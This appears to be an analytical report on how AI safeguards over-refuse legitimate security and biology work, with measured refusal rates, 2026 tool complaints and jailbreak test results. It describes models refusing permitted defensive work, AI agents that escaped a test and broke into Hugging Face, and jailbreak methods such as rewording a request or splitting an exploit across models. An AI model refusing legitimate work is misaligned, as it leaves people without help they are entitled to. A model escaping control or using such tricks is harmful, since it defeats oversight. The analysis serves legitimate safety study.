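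Even this smallest correction made the models about as safe as full training did, and their scores in maths, science and coding stayed close to the originals. The largest model scored slightly lower on two coding tests, and the smallest sometimes improved. A developer can therefore teach a reasoning model to refuse harmful requests with little or no loss of coding accuracy. The method worked less well on models that had not been trained to reason. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also used only direct harmful requests, so they did not show that the models could resist jailbreaks.

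They also did not check whether the models refused harmless requests, which a good accuracy score cannot show. Among the Llama models that Kim and Kim trained, the version with stock refusals averaged 54.1% on six tests of general ability, and the version with reasons alone averaged 53.3%. But the first answered only 39% of the harmless XSTest questions, while the second answered 71%.

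## Which legitimate technical work is refused most?

Language models most often refuse legitimate work that involves the same material as an attack, such as studying malware, looking for vulnerabilities or investigating a break-in. Biologists have the most trouble with work on pathogens, though Claude Fable 5.1 also refused some ordinary human genetics. The best measurements of refusals on real security requests cover models released in 2024. For newer systems, the evidence is mostly company notices, bug reports and one well-documented incident. These show what kinds of work the safeguards stopped, but rarely how often.

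### Requests from a cyber defence competition

Researchers wrote or generated the questions in XSTest and OR-Bench to look alarming, so those tests provide little evidence of how models handle a cyber defender's routine requests. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) instead analysed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend working computer systems while professionals attack them. The researchers, who work at the data company Scale AI, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B.

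The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2% of the total. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. These three rates average 12.1%, so each model seems to have handled about a third of the requests. If the models received different requests, that could explain some of the gap in their refusal rates.

Refusals varied even more by task.

| Task | What it involves | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| System hardening | Changing settings to make a computer harder to attack | 43.8% |
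| Malware analysis | Working out what a malicious program does | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | Looking for weaknesses in a system | 22.7% |
| Incident response | Investigating and repairing a break-in | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | Searching records of a system's activity | 0% |

Hardening is a surprising category to come first, because a request to make a server more secure doesn't sound like an attack. The way the researchers counted refusals may be part of the reason. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any one of a set of phrases, including "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A helpful answer about hardening might well tell a student to close a connection that "could be used for" an attack, and it would have been counted as a refusal.

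Three of the researchers checked the method by reading 200 answers. The search had marked 50% of them as refusals, but the researchers counted only 35%. The two methods agreed on 80% of the answers, which means the researchers rejected 35 of the 100 refusals the search had found and identified 5 it had missed.

Campbell and colleagues conclude that their published rates are upper bounds, but the overall rate may not be one. The search marked half of the checked answers as refusals but only 12% of the whole collection, so the checked answers were not typical. If the same error rates held throughout, the search would have wrongly marked about 100 answers and missed about 105 real refusals, and the overall rate would stay close to 12%. The rates for individual tasks could still be badly wrong.

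The zero refusal rate for log analysis may also understate how often such work is refused, because it covers only requests that mentioned none of the other subjects. The researchers sorted requests by keyword and assigned each one to the first task that matched, with log analysis last. A student's request to search a log for signs of a breach therefore counted as incident response. Campbell and colleagues don't give the number of requests for each task, but the tasks with high refusal rates must have been a fairly small part of the total, or the average would be well above 12.2%.

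### Attack vocabulary and claims of permission

The researchers also compared requests containing at least one of eleven attack-related words, such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell", with requests containing none. The models refused 30.5% of the first group and 11.2% of the second. Campbell and colleagues call the two groups equivalent in meaning, but students wrote the requests for different purposes, and one that mentions an exploit may also be for something riskier.

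These words explain few of the refusals. The published rates imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained any of them, and that the models refused about 36 of those. So more than 250 of the 291 refusals were of requests that contained none of the words.

The researchers got a similar result when they tried to predict which requests the models would refuse. They scored each method by how often it rated a refused request as more likely to be refused than an answered one, so guessing would score 0.5. Predictions based on the listed words and claims of permission together scored 0.57. Predictions based on an embedding, which represents the meaning of a whole request as a list of numbers, scored 0.83. The models were probably reacting to a request's overall resemblance to harmful ones, not just to particular words.

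Students who said they were authorised or on the defending team had 21.8% of their requests refused, compared with 11.6% for everyone else. Among requests with attack vocabulary, 50.0% were refused when they included such a claim and 28.7% when they didn't. The 50.0% figure is probably based on only about ten requests, since including them raises the refusal rate for all requests with attack vocabulary to just 30.5%.

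Campbell and colleagues suggest two explanations. A claim of permission may signal that a request is sensitive, or models may have learned to associate such claims with attacks because attackers often make them. Students may also have mentioned permission mainly when they expected a refusal. To check whether the claims mattered, the researchers had a model remove them from the refused requests and keep the technical content. The refusal rate for that group fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Chance could account for some of the fall, because a model can answer a request it refused a minute earlier and the paper doesn't describe retrying the original wording. The Java repair test in the previous section gives firmer evidence that a claim of permission can make refusal more likely, because Li and colleagues changed only the wording.

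Honest work in the competition was not always defensive, as one of the rewritten requests shows. A student asked Llama for a program to train competitors by trying default passwords on every web application on a network every five seconds. Llama refused, but it outlined such a program when the request was reworded to say the purpose was "to enhance our skills". The student had a good reason, but an intruder could use the same program, and Llama could not check who was asking.

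All three models date from 2024, and developers have since changed how they train models and the classifiers they put around them. The percentages therefore can't be applied to Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra. It is also unclear how much the refusals mattered to the students. Campbell and colleagues describe a comparison between each team's refusal rate and its competition score, but they don't report the result.

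### Coding tools in 2026

More recent evidence comes from coding tools, beginning in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as highly capable in cybersecurity under its own risk framework. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that classifiers sent suspicious traffic to the older GPT-5.2. The company expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic", including some unrelated work that a classifier might mistake for security work.

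These early checks applied to whole accounts, so a single mistake could put a programmer on the weaker model even for unrelated work. Users could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity. OpenAI planned to check individual requests instead in most cases.

At first, users could easily miss the change. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, a paying user wrote that Codex had become slower and felt different one afternoon. The user turned on logging and found that GPT-5.2 had produced the answer. The rerouting later returned, even though the user had by then gone through OpenAI's verification. OpenAI said it still planned to add notifications to all versions of Codex, according to a notice that a user quoted in the thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* on the company's forum. Complaints from the weeks before notifications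 were added probably understate the problem, because people who hadn't noticed the switch couldn't report it.

Users of Anthropic's Claude Code filed more than 30 reports in April about blocks on apparently harmless content, according to SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, which summarises an article in The Register. The blocked material included cybersecurity teaching exercises, work on the structure of biological molecules, and prompts in Russian. Some users said that Anthropic's API did not recognise their approved exemptions for security work.

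Users of the code editor Cursor had similar trouble. In the support thread *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, a reply on Cursor's behalf said that Opus 4.7 had "noticeably stricter filters than 4.6" and that Cursor was seeing many false positives on legitimate code. Another user, in *Claude opus 4.7* (2026), reported blocks on changing a setting from true to false and on writing "Hello, world!" The blocks became more frequent as the user repeated the same prompt. Nothing in these prompts resembles an attack, so earlier messages or text added by the editor may have triggered the classifier. The user named both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7, so it is not certain which model was involved.

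Some of the April refusals may not have come from a classifier. Rentier Digital's *Opus 4.7 Refuses to Edit Code It Just Read* blames three sentences that Claude Code adds whenever it reads a file. Helper agents took these sentences as an order not to add to the code, so they read the files, wrote a report and stopped. If this diagnosis is right, retraining Anthropic's classifier would not have helped these users.

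Complaint counts alone do not show how often models refuse requests. Thirty complaints could come from thousands of requests or from hundreds of millions. The number can also rise because a tool has more users or because a news story encourages people to complain. Many people who are blocked rephrase the request instead of complaining.

The third episode, in July, involved a different kind of safeguard. Codex normally works in a sandbox, which limits what it can change. To do something outside the sandbox, it needs approval from either the user or a separate agent that reviews the request. OpenAI introduced this reviewer partly because people approved commands they didn't understand, and partly because constant questions slowed the work down. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer should block actions such as sending private data to untrusted destinations, searching for passwords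 and causing serious, irreversible damage. It is meant to catch harmful actions by the coding agent, so it is not primarily a defence against jailbreaks.

On 9 July OpenAI released a version of Codex with new instructions for the reviewer. In *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, a post on his Codex blog, Vaughan writes that the reviewer then mistook routine development for attacks. It treated uploading code to a programmer's own private repository as data theft, and publishing software packages as an attempt to tamper with other people's programs. OpenAI restored the old instructions on 13 July and, in a release note that Vaughan quotes, blamed "a prompting regression", meaning that the new instructions had made the reviewer worse. The note confirms the fault, but the examples are Vaughan's.

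Vaughan also lists reports about Codex's separate cybersecurity classifier, including several from people who were administering servers, maintaining their own code or doing authorised defensive work. He used such reports to compile a list of likely trigger words, such as "token", "payload" and "HMAC" (a standard way to check that a message hasn't been altered). The list is plausible, but users know only what they typed and whether they were blocked. Finding the real triggers would require changing one word at a time, and Vaughan doesn't describe doing this.

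### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had the same problem in July 2026, when AI agents broke into its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's servers. The agents then collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. To find out what they had done, the security team had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events.

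The team first sent this material to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and none of the attack data or stolen credentials left the company. Hugging Face did not name the commercial models, but DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that they were Claude Opus and Fable.

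Talos, Cisco's security research group, cites the incident as an example of the "safety penalty", its term for the time defenders lose when a safeguard blocks legitimate work. Talos says the switch to GLM-5.2 delayed the response. Hugging Face mentions no delay in its account, though setting up a second model must have taken some time. Talos more persuasively points out that Hugging Face runs such models as its business. A hospital or a small firm might have had to read the log by hand.

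Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model of their own tested and ready before an attack, but added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It also noted that its attacker had not been bound by any usage policy, whichever model was involved. The intruders later turned out to be OpenAI models that had escaped from a test. According to Talos, OpenAI had deliberately removed their safeguards for that test. The incident therefore shows a safeguard stopping a defender, but it is poor evidence of how easily criminals avoid safeguards.

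The blocked log can be reconciled with the competition data, in which the models refused no log analysis. Campbell and colleagues would probably have counted a request like Hugging Face's as incident response or vulnerability assessment. An ordinary log lists logins and error messages, but a log from an attack also contains the attacker's commands, and a classifier that reads the whole request will find them.

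Talos advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse. Counting refusals across all of a team's requests would give refusal rates, which can't be calculated from complaints and incidents alone.

### Biology

Much work in biology, like much work in software, is dual use. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, LatchBio, which makes software for analysing biological data, ran the model 10,552 times on its own benchmarks. Fable 5.1 refused every long task and nearly every task on biosecurity or developing treatments. On one treatment benchmark, it answered 7 of 100 tasks.

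As in security work, refusals depended heavily on the subject. Fable 5.1 almost always refused tasks about pathogens, such as how a virus escapes the immune system or how bacteria resist drugs. It also refused some human genetics tasks with less obvious risks, including how a person's genetic variants affect their response to a drug. It never refused a task about model organisms, which are common laboratory animals such as zebrafish and mice.

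Fable 5.1 also wrote software for biologists, such as scripts to correct for differences between batches of samples, and helped to choose statistical tests. It would count how many positions in a genome differed from a reference, but was more likely to refuse when asked what those differences meant. So a programmer building laboratory tools would have had much less trouble than a scientist trying to interpret the results.

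The refusal rate also depended on the harness, the program that gives a model its instructions and tools. On the SpatialBench-Verified benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in the Pi harness and 16.8% in Claude Code. It refused more often in Pi on every benchmark LatchBio tried. The earlier Opus 5 refused more often in Claude Code on every benchmark except those on biosecurity.

A harness can affect refusals through the text it adds to a request or the steps it leads the model to take. The reversal suggests that which harness triggers more refusals depends on the model's safeguards. A single published refusal rate can therefore mislead, since Fable 5.1 refused about half of these tasks in Pi but about a sixth in Claude Code.

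On biosecurity tasks, most refusals came almost immediately, so a classifier had probably blocked the request before Fable 5.1 started work. On the other benchmarks, most came later, typically after the model had run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens, or pieces of words. LatchBio suspects that the raw data triggered the safeguards, because in 40% of these later refusals the model had opened a type of file used for measurements of individual cells. That figure would be more informative if LatchBio had also reported how often the model opened such files in runs it finished.

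Late refusals waste more work than immediate ones, because a scientist may already have waited for several stages of the analysis instead of moving to another model at the start. LatchBio recommends setting up a fallback model so that the completed work isn't lost.

### Policy and mistakes

Most of these tasks are dual use, and whether they are harmful depends on facts outside the text, such as who owns the network or who submits the log. The blocks on "Hello, world!" and on changing a setting don't fit this pattern and are more likely faults in the software or the classifier.

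Developers' policies help distinguish intended blocks from mistaken ones. Anthropic's list from July 2026 blocks authorised attack testing but allows secure coding and log analysis. OpenAI's notice for GPT-5.3-Codex lists malware analysis, vulnerability research and large-scale scanning as dual use, and directs people doing potentially high-risk work to its verification programme. The table applies these policies to the main examples, although the 2024 models in the competition study predate these policies.

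| Work | Likely cause of the block |
|---|---|
| Testing default passwords across a network | Policy, because it is a form of attack testing |
| Malware analysis | Policy at OpenAI, for users it has not verified |
| System hardening | Mistake by the model, or by the search that counted refusals |
| Analysing the log of an attack | Mistake or safety margin, if the models were Anthropic's |
| Changing a setting from true to false | Mistake |
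| Uploading code to one's own private repository | Mistake, which OpenAI corrected |
| Research on dangerous pathogens | Policy |
| Predicting a patient's response to a drug | Unclear |

The last case is unclear because Anthropic deliberately redirected many biology questions and did not publish as detailed a list for biology as for cybersecurity.

Mistakes also seem most common just after a change. The complaints about GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.7 followed the release of new models with stricter safeguards, and the Codex reviewer failed on the day its instructions changed. In June 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers "to respond to new threats". A refusal rate measured in a system's first week may therefore be higher than the rate a few months later, unless another jailbreak has prompted another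 change by then.

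## What protection do these restrictions buy?

Fable 5's safeguards made harmful cyber help much harder to get than from earlier Claude models. The July patch probably added little, because weaker models could reproduce everything in the Amazon report. The patch's value depends on whether the same technique would have worked on flaws that only Fable 5 can find, and nobody has published a test of that.

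### How hard was Fable 5 to jailbreak?

Before launch, Anthropic gave outside testers hacking tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would probably be due to the safeguards rather than a lack of ability. Anthropic's June system card gives the results.

| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions about attacks, then some steps of longer attacks, but no reliable way to complete one |
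| Gray Swan, public contest | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one simple task |
| Gray Swan, private contest | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting an earlier method, about five more seeking a universal jailbreak | An attack on a Firefox flaw and several simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak |
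| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No ransomware |

The 1,000 hours that Anthropic cited at launch are weaker evidence than they sound. Contestants spent most of those hours on Opus 4.8, could not automate their attacks through the API, and could not go back a step after a block. The UK institute had fewer restrictions and got its first forbidden answers within hours. It warned against using its times to compare models, since it was still adapting its methods to long tasks. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the same institute had found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in six hours that April.

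Anthropic also ran one automated attacker against several of its models. The attacker completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. This is the most direct comparison, but it may overstate Fable 5's resistance to attack, because Anthropic had trained the classifiers partly on attacks from its own automated attackers.

Outsiders found the same trend. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines* reports that 130 jailbreaks in its catalogue worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, although the suspension cut testing of Fable 5 short. In late July the research group FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four models for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that less than $300 was enough for either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but that the safeguards on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood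 the tests.

Fable 5.1 did about as well. According to Anthropic's September system card, Trajectory Labs spent 74 hours and over 6,500 requests without getting a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, the testers did get a working exploit by asking Fable 5.1 for pieces that each looked harmless and a weaker model for the dangerous parts. A classifier could stop this only by blocking a lot of ordinary repair work. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information on 2 of 200 harmful and dual-use questions.

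Anthropic reported that the US government's testing centre, CAISI, considered the safeguards "extraordinarily strong", but Anthropic gave no hours, tasks or success rates. The June results all predate the patch, so they apply to the launch safeguards. They also show that the patch had little room to improve on those safeguards. On Anthropic's own test, it could have lowered the attacker's success rate by at most 5 percentage points.

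### What the safeguards withhold

Strong safeguards are worth more when they block a capability that attackers cannot get elsewhere. With safeguards off, the model behind Fable 5 was far better than Opus 4.8 at building attacks, but its lead at finding flaws was much smaller.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Crash open-source software through a memory error | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| Reproduce a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |
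| Turn a known Firefox crash into a working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |

Blocking exploit-writing therefore withholds a lot from an attacker who would otherwise rely on Opus 4.8, while blocking the search for flaws withholds less. The gap between models in finding flaws had shrunk further by September, when Anthropic's newer Opus 5 caused crashes in 79.4% of the open-source tests, about the same as Mythos 5. Opus 5 still wrote working Firefox exploits in only 52.4% of trials.

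The UK institute judged that Mythos 5 could attack a small company's weakly defended network once it had a way in. The institute's test networks had no staff responding to alarms, so the result is weaker evidence about well-defended targets.

### Misuse that Anthropic detected

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company found hackers using its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos.

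That is what one would expect if the safeguards worked. However, the public had access to Fable 5 for only about two of those nine months, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it notices. Some attackers also may not have needed a stronger model.

Attackers did a great deal of damage with the weaker models. A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. A group in China used Claude to search network equipment for unknown flaws and found more than a dozen possible ones in a month. One French-speaking activist broke into at least 14 political and media organisations. AI mainly saved the attackers labour, and Anthropic notes that none of the operations depended on an entirely new kind of attack.

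Safeguards on the strongest model could not have prevented these operations, but they could prevent worse ones in which the activist also has a model that turns most Firefox crashes into exploits.

### How serious was the Amazon jailbreak?

In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and add the scores. The last column shows how the criteria apply to the Amazon finding.

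| Criterion | What it measures | Amazon finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | None shown |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | Several flaws |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn it into an attack | Several manual steps |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain it | Very easily, as it was a plain request to fix code |

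The draft rates a finding CJS-0 if it scores zero for capability gain, regardless of other factors. Every model that Anthropic tried could produce the report's one exploit demonstration, so the finding rates CJS-0 under this rule.

A jailbreak's rating depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

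But the Amazon researchers tested only flaws that weaker models could also find, so the experiment could not have shown a capability gain even if the technique offered one. CJS-0 is a fair rating for the demonstration, but the technique might deserve a higher one. The draft also lets assessors raise a rating when a developer has no quick fix, so Moussouris's argument that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour would count towards a higher rating. It is unclear, however, whether assessors can raise a rating when the capability gain is zero.

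CNAS suggested four criteria shortly before Anthropic proposed its own. One of them, depth, is whether a jailbreak yields a single answer, a conversation or a long autonomous attack. It would have separated the UK institute's quick success from its slower and less reliable one. CNAS also wanted officials to test each reported jailbreak on other companies' models and to match their response to its severity. In June the government restricted access while the severity was still in dispute. The industry was still working on a common scale in November, when the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, proposed one modelled on the ratings for software flaws (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*).

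The demonstrated severity alone did not justify a patch that interrupted routine debugging. The best reason for a strong response was the technique's simplicity. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* argued that if users could easily jailbreak Fable's safeguards, the model could pose national security risks large enough to prompt government intervention. That possibility is a good reason to test the technique on harder flaws immediately, but a weaker reason to block code repairs before the results are known.

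Anthropic also had to get its model back online. If the alternative was a longer suspension, even programmers who lost some debugging help were better off with the patch. Anthropic's later policy suggests that it saw little lasting value in blocking this kind of work. Fable 5.1 lets any user look for vulnerabilities in source code, and the policy also permits repairs, tests that check them and inputs that demonstrate a flaw. Most of what the Amazon researchers obtained in June would have been allowed in September.

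### Do restrictions favour attackers?

Many critics of the safeguards make a substitution argument, which has three premises:

1. Attackers can use models that no safeguard restricts, such as open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.
2. Those models are good enough for the attacks they want to carry out.
3. Defenders rely on commercial models and have to accept their safeguards.

If all three are true, restrictions hinder defenders more than attackers.

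Attackers blocked by these restrictions can download GLM-5.2 or Kimi K2.7 or, going by FAR.AI's results, jailbreak some commercial models for a few hundred dollars.

Whether those models are good enough depends on the attack. They were good enough for the flaws in the Amazon report. But even Opus 4.8 was far behind at turning a browser crash into an exploit, and GPT-5.5 scored lower than Opus 4.8 on ExploitBench, another test of exploit-building. Anthropic's system cards give no scores for open-weight models on these tests, so the size of the gap for those models, which matters most to the argument, is uncertain. The gap is probably shrinking, since F5's *Capability is closing the open closed gap* (2026) describes open models catching up in capability while differences in security stay the same.

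The protection also depends on the attacker's skill. *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, a newsletter post by mtslive, argues that Mythos is much more dangerous than GLM-5.2 in the hands of an amateur, but a state with hundreds of experts would gain far less from it. It adds that tricking Fable 5 into one forbidden answer is much easier than avoiding detection throughout a 32-step network takeover. On this view, the safeguards mostly hold back unskilled attackers attempting long operations.

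Attackers' behaviour also suggests that open models are not a full substitute. The activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys to AI services. Another criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, but failed. Stolen keys are also attractive because they provide free computing and make the attacker's activity look like the owner's. But the group already had stolen keys when it went after the unreleased model, so it presumably wanted the extra capability. This evidence is biased, because Anthropic sees the attackers who use Claude and not those who are content with an open model.

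Defenders are less restricted than the third premise implies. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 during an incident, though smaller organisations may not have that option.

The argument is therefore strong for finding and repairing ordinary flaws, the kind of work the July patch interrupted, but weak for advanced exploits, where restricted models had a large lead and few programmers need help.

### When the fallback model is the weak point

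Sending flagged requests to Opus 4.8 makes sense if the user is the attacker, because the attacker gets a less capable assistant. It can backfire if the user is the victim of a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a file or web page for the user's model to read and obey. If the hidden text triggers a classifier, a weaker model takes over with the malicious instructions still in its context.

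Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 against prompt injection with fallback switched on and, in these results, without the extra filters it uses to detect injections.

| Test | Share handled by fallback | Attacks that succeeded on fallback | Attacks that succeeded on Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, usual attacker | 95% | 9.77% | 0 of 369 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | About 64% | About 89% | 0 of 2,826 |
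| Web browsing | About 16% | 21 of about 176 | 8 of about 924 |
| Gray Swan's general benchmark | 23% | 1 of 1,653 | 4 of 5,471 |

The 89% success rate on the fallback model is an estimate. Attacks succeeded 56.87% of the time overall, and every success was on the fallback model, which handled about 64% of requests (0.5687 / 0.64 ≈ 0.89). Attacks in the browsing test were over ten times as likely to succeed after a fallback, but fallback made no difference on the general benchmark.

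paddo concludes that the safety mechanism is the weakest link in the system, while accepting that classifiers are supposed to react to adversarial cyber tasks. Anthropic's reply is that the coding tests were deliberately generous to the attacker. Gray Swan had trained its attacker on the same 40 scenarios it was tested on, and gave it 200 tries at each. Real attackers rarely know their target so well, and repeated attempts may give them away. Anthropic's injection filters also cut the stronger attacker's success rate from 56.87% to 12.80%. With the full set of protections in the browsing test, no attack succeeded.

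Another weakness of the comparison is that the classifiers determined which attacks reached Opus 4.8. Those may have been the most aggressive ones, and some might have worked on Fable 5.1 too. Running the same attacks on Fable 5.1 with fallback switched off would show whether they do. Still, none of the 3,195 requests that Fable 5.1 handled itself in the two coding tests led to a successful attack, so the fallback probably does add some risk. A programmer whose harmless debugging goes to Opus 4.8 may get a weaker answer and also be more exposed to malicious text in the code. The coding scores in earlier sections don't measure that exposure.

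### Comparing the costs

A patch is worth having if the harm it prevents exceeds the cost of the work it interrupts:

A × q × H > N × d × C

On the left, A is the number of attackers who would try the technique each month, q is the chance that the patch prevents a given attack, and H is the harm such an attack would do. On the right, N is the number of harmless tasks each month, d is the extra share of those tasks that the patch diverts, and C is the average loss from a diversion. If an attacker can get the same help from another model, the patch doesn't prevent the attack, which lowers q.

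Suppose 100 attackers a month would try the technique, and each successful attack would do $500,000 of harm. Suppose also that programmers bring the model 10 million harmless tasks and the patch diverts 1% of them, or 100,000. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Assumption | q | C | Harm prevented per month | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patch stops one attack in 100 | 1% | $2 | $500,000 | $200,000 |
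| Other models usually provide the same help | 0.1% | $2 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Some diverted repairs leave flaws that attackers exploit | 1% | $7 | $500,000 | $700,000 |
| The technique exposes flaws that only Fable 5 can find | 10% | $7 | $5,000,000 | $700,000 |

The extra $5 in the last two rows comes from assuming that one diversion in 100,000 leads to a $500,000 break-in that a better repair would have prevented. Even a failure this rare reverses the result in the third row.

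For the July patch, the evidence from weaker models suggests that q is low, so the patch could easily have done more harm than good. A ban on writing advanced exploits looks better on the same test. Weaker models are poor substitutes for that work, so q is higher, and few ordinary programming tasks involve exploits, so d stays low.

Anthropic has not published N or d for the patch. It could estimate d by running the old and new classifiers on the same traffic, and it keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. Mowshowitz proposes testing the technique on flaws that weaker models cannot exploit, which would help narrow down q.

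The harm, H, is harder to estimate because a single disaster could outweigh thousands of ordinary break-ins. If the patch had one chance in 50,000 each month of preventing a $10 billion attack on a power grid, that alone would be worth $200,000 a month, as much as the cost in the first row. An official worried about such an attack could reasonably support the patch even if it almost never stopped anything. But this holds only if the attacker could not have got the same help from a weaker model.

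## Can false positives be reduced without weakening the defence?

False positives can be reduced without weakening the defence, at least for weapons questions. On those, a newer version of Anthropic's classifiers refused fewer requests than the old one, and attackers got past it less often. Anthropic has also reduced the number of requests it blocks on Claude Fable several times since July 2026. Part of that reduction came from permitting work it used to forbid, and Anthropic has published less about the harmful requests its filters still catch than about the harmless ones they now let through.

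### Three ways to block less

A safeguard has improved if it blocks fewer harmless requests and still catches the same share of harmful ones, including new attacks designed to get past it. A drop in false positives alone doesn't show improvement, because any developer can achieve it by blocking less of everything.

The hypothetical classifier from the section on thresholds shows the difference. Its scores averaged 20 for harmless requests, 69 for openly harmful ones and 59 for disguised harmful ones, and it blocked any request scoring above 46. The table compares two ways of cutting its false positives by 79%.

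| Version | Harmless requests flagged | Openly harmful requests caught | Disguised harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, threshold 46 | 0.5% | 98.9% | 90.3% |
| Threshold raised to 51 | 0.1% | 96.4% | 78.8% |
| Retrained so that harmless requests average 15, threshold 46 | 0.1% | 98.9% | 90.3% |

Raising the threshold increases the share of disguised requests that get through from 9.7% to 21.2%, while retraining does not increase it. Harmless users would benefit equally from either change, and the developer could truthfully announce the same reduction in false positives.

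A developer can also reduce blocks by changing the policy. Suppose a filter blocks 10,000 requests a month, and 4,000 of them are searches for vulnerabilities, which the policy forbids. If the developer permits these searches, blocks fall by 40%, but the classifier is no more accurate. The number of false positives stays the same, because those 4,000 blocks were correct under the old policy. Permitting the searches may well be right, but that depends on who benefits from them, not on error rates.

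A retrained classifier has to be tested on new attacks, because it will usually catch the ones in its training data. The old and new versions should also be tested on the same harmless requests, because users learn to avoid wording that gets blocked, and the block rate on live traffic can therefore fall even if the classifier stays the same.

### The biology revision of August 2026

At launch, Fable 5 sent almost every biology question to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that this was deliberate, because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. According to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the blocking became a running joke, and some users reported sessions that stopped mid-task.

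Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the new rules, which Anthropic then used to produce new training examples and retrain the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Fable 5 could now explain lab results and symptoms, help students, and support doctors with more clinical tasks.

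Total fallbacks fell by less than 85%, and by different amounts on different products. If biology caused half of a product's fallbacks, the total would have fallen by about 43%. In a coding tool where biology caused a tenth of them, the total would have fallen by 8.5%, which a programmer might not notice.

The revision seems to combine all three kinds of change. Anthropic says that the classifier got better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones, and that it also moved the boundary so that fewer harmless requests fall inside the safety margin. Anthropic had deliberately blocked many of the questions that now get through. The policy on professional research stayed in place, and requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. This fits LatchBio's finding a month later that Fable 5.1 refused nearly every task on biosecurity or developing treatments.

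Anthropic says only that it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful content and dual-use research. It gives no catch rate for either version and describes no attack on the new one. "Generally" could mean that the classifier catches 99% of harmful requests or 90%, and ten times as many would get through at 90%.

Allowing questions about blood tests probably weakens protection very little, because they have little to do with weapons. But a narrower filter could let through dangerous questions disguised as medical ones, which a filter that blocks nearly all biology would stop. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. A small loss of protection would also matter more here than it did for the Amazon jailbreak. Weaker models could reproduce everything in the Amazon report, but Anthropic's assessments found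 that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon capabilities unavailable anywhere else.

### Fable 5.1 and the search for vulnerabilities

Fable 5.1, released in September, interrupted Claude Code sessions for cybersecurity reasons about 60% less often. In *Claude Fable 5.1*, a post on the software vendor Waxell's blog, Kelly treats this as screening that Anthropic has withdrawn and customers must now do themselves. That would be right if the interruptions that no longer occur had been stopping attacks.

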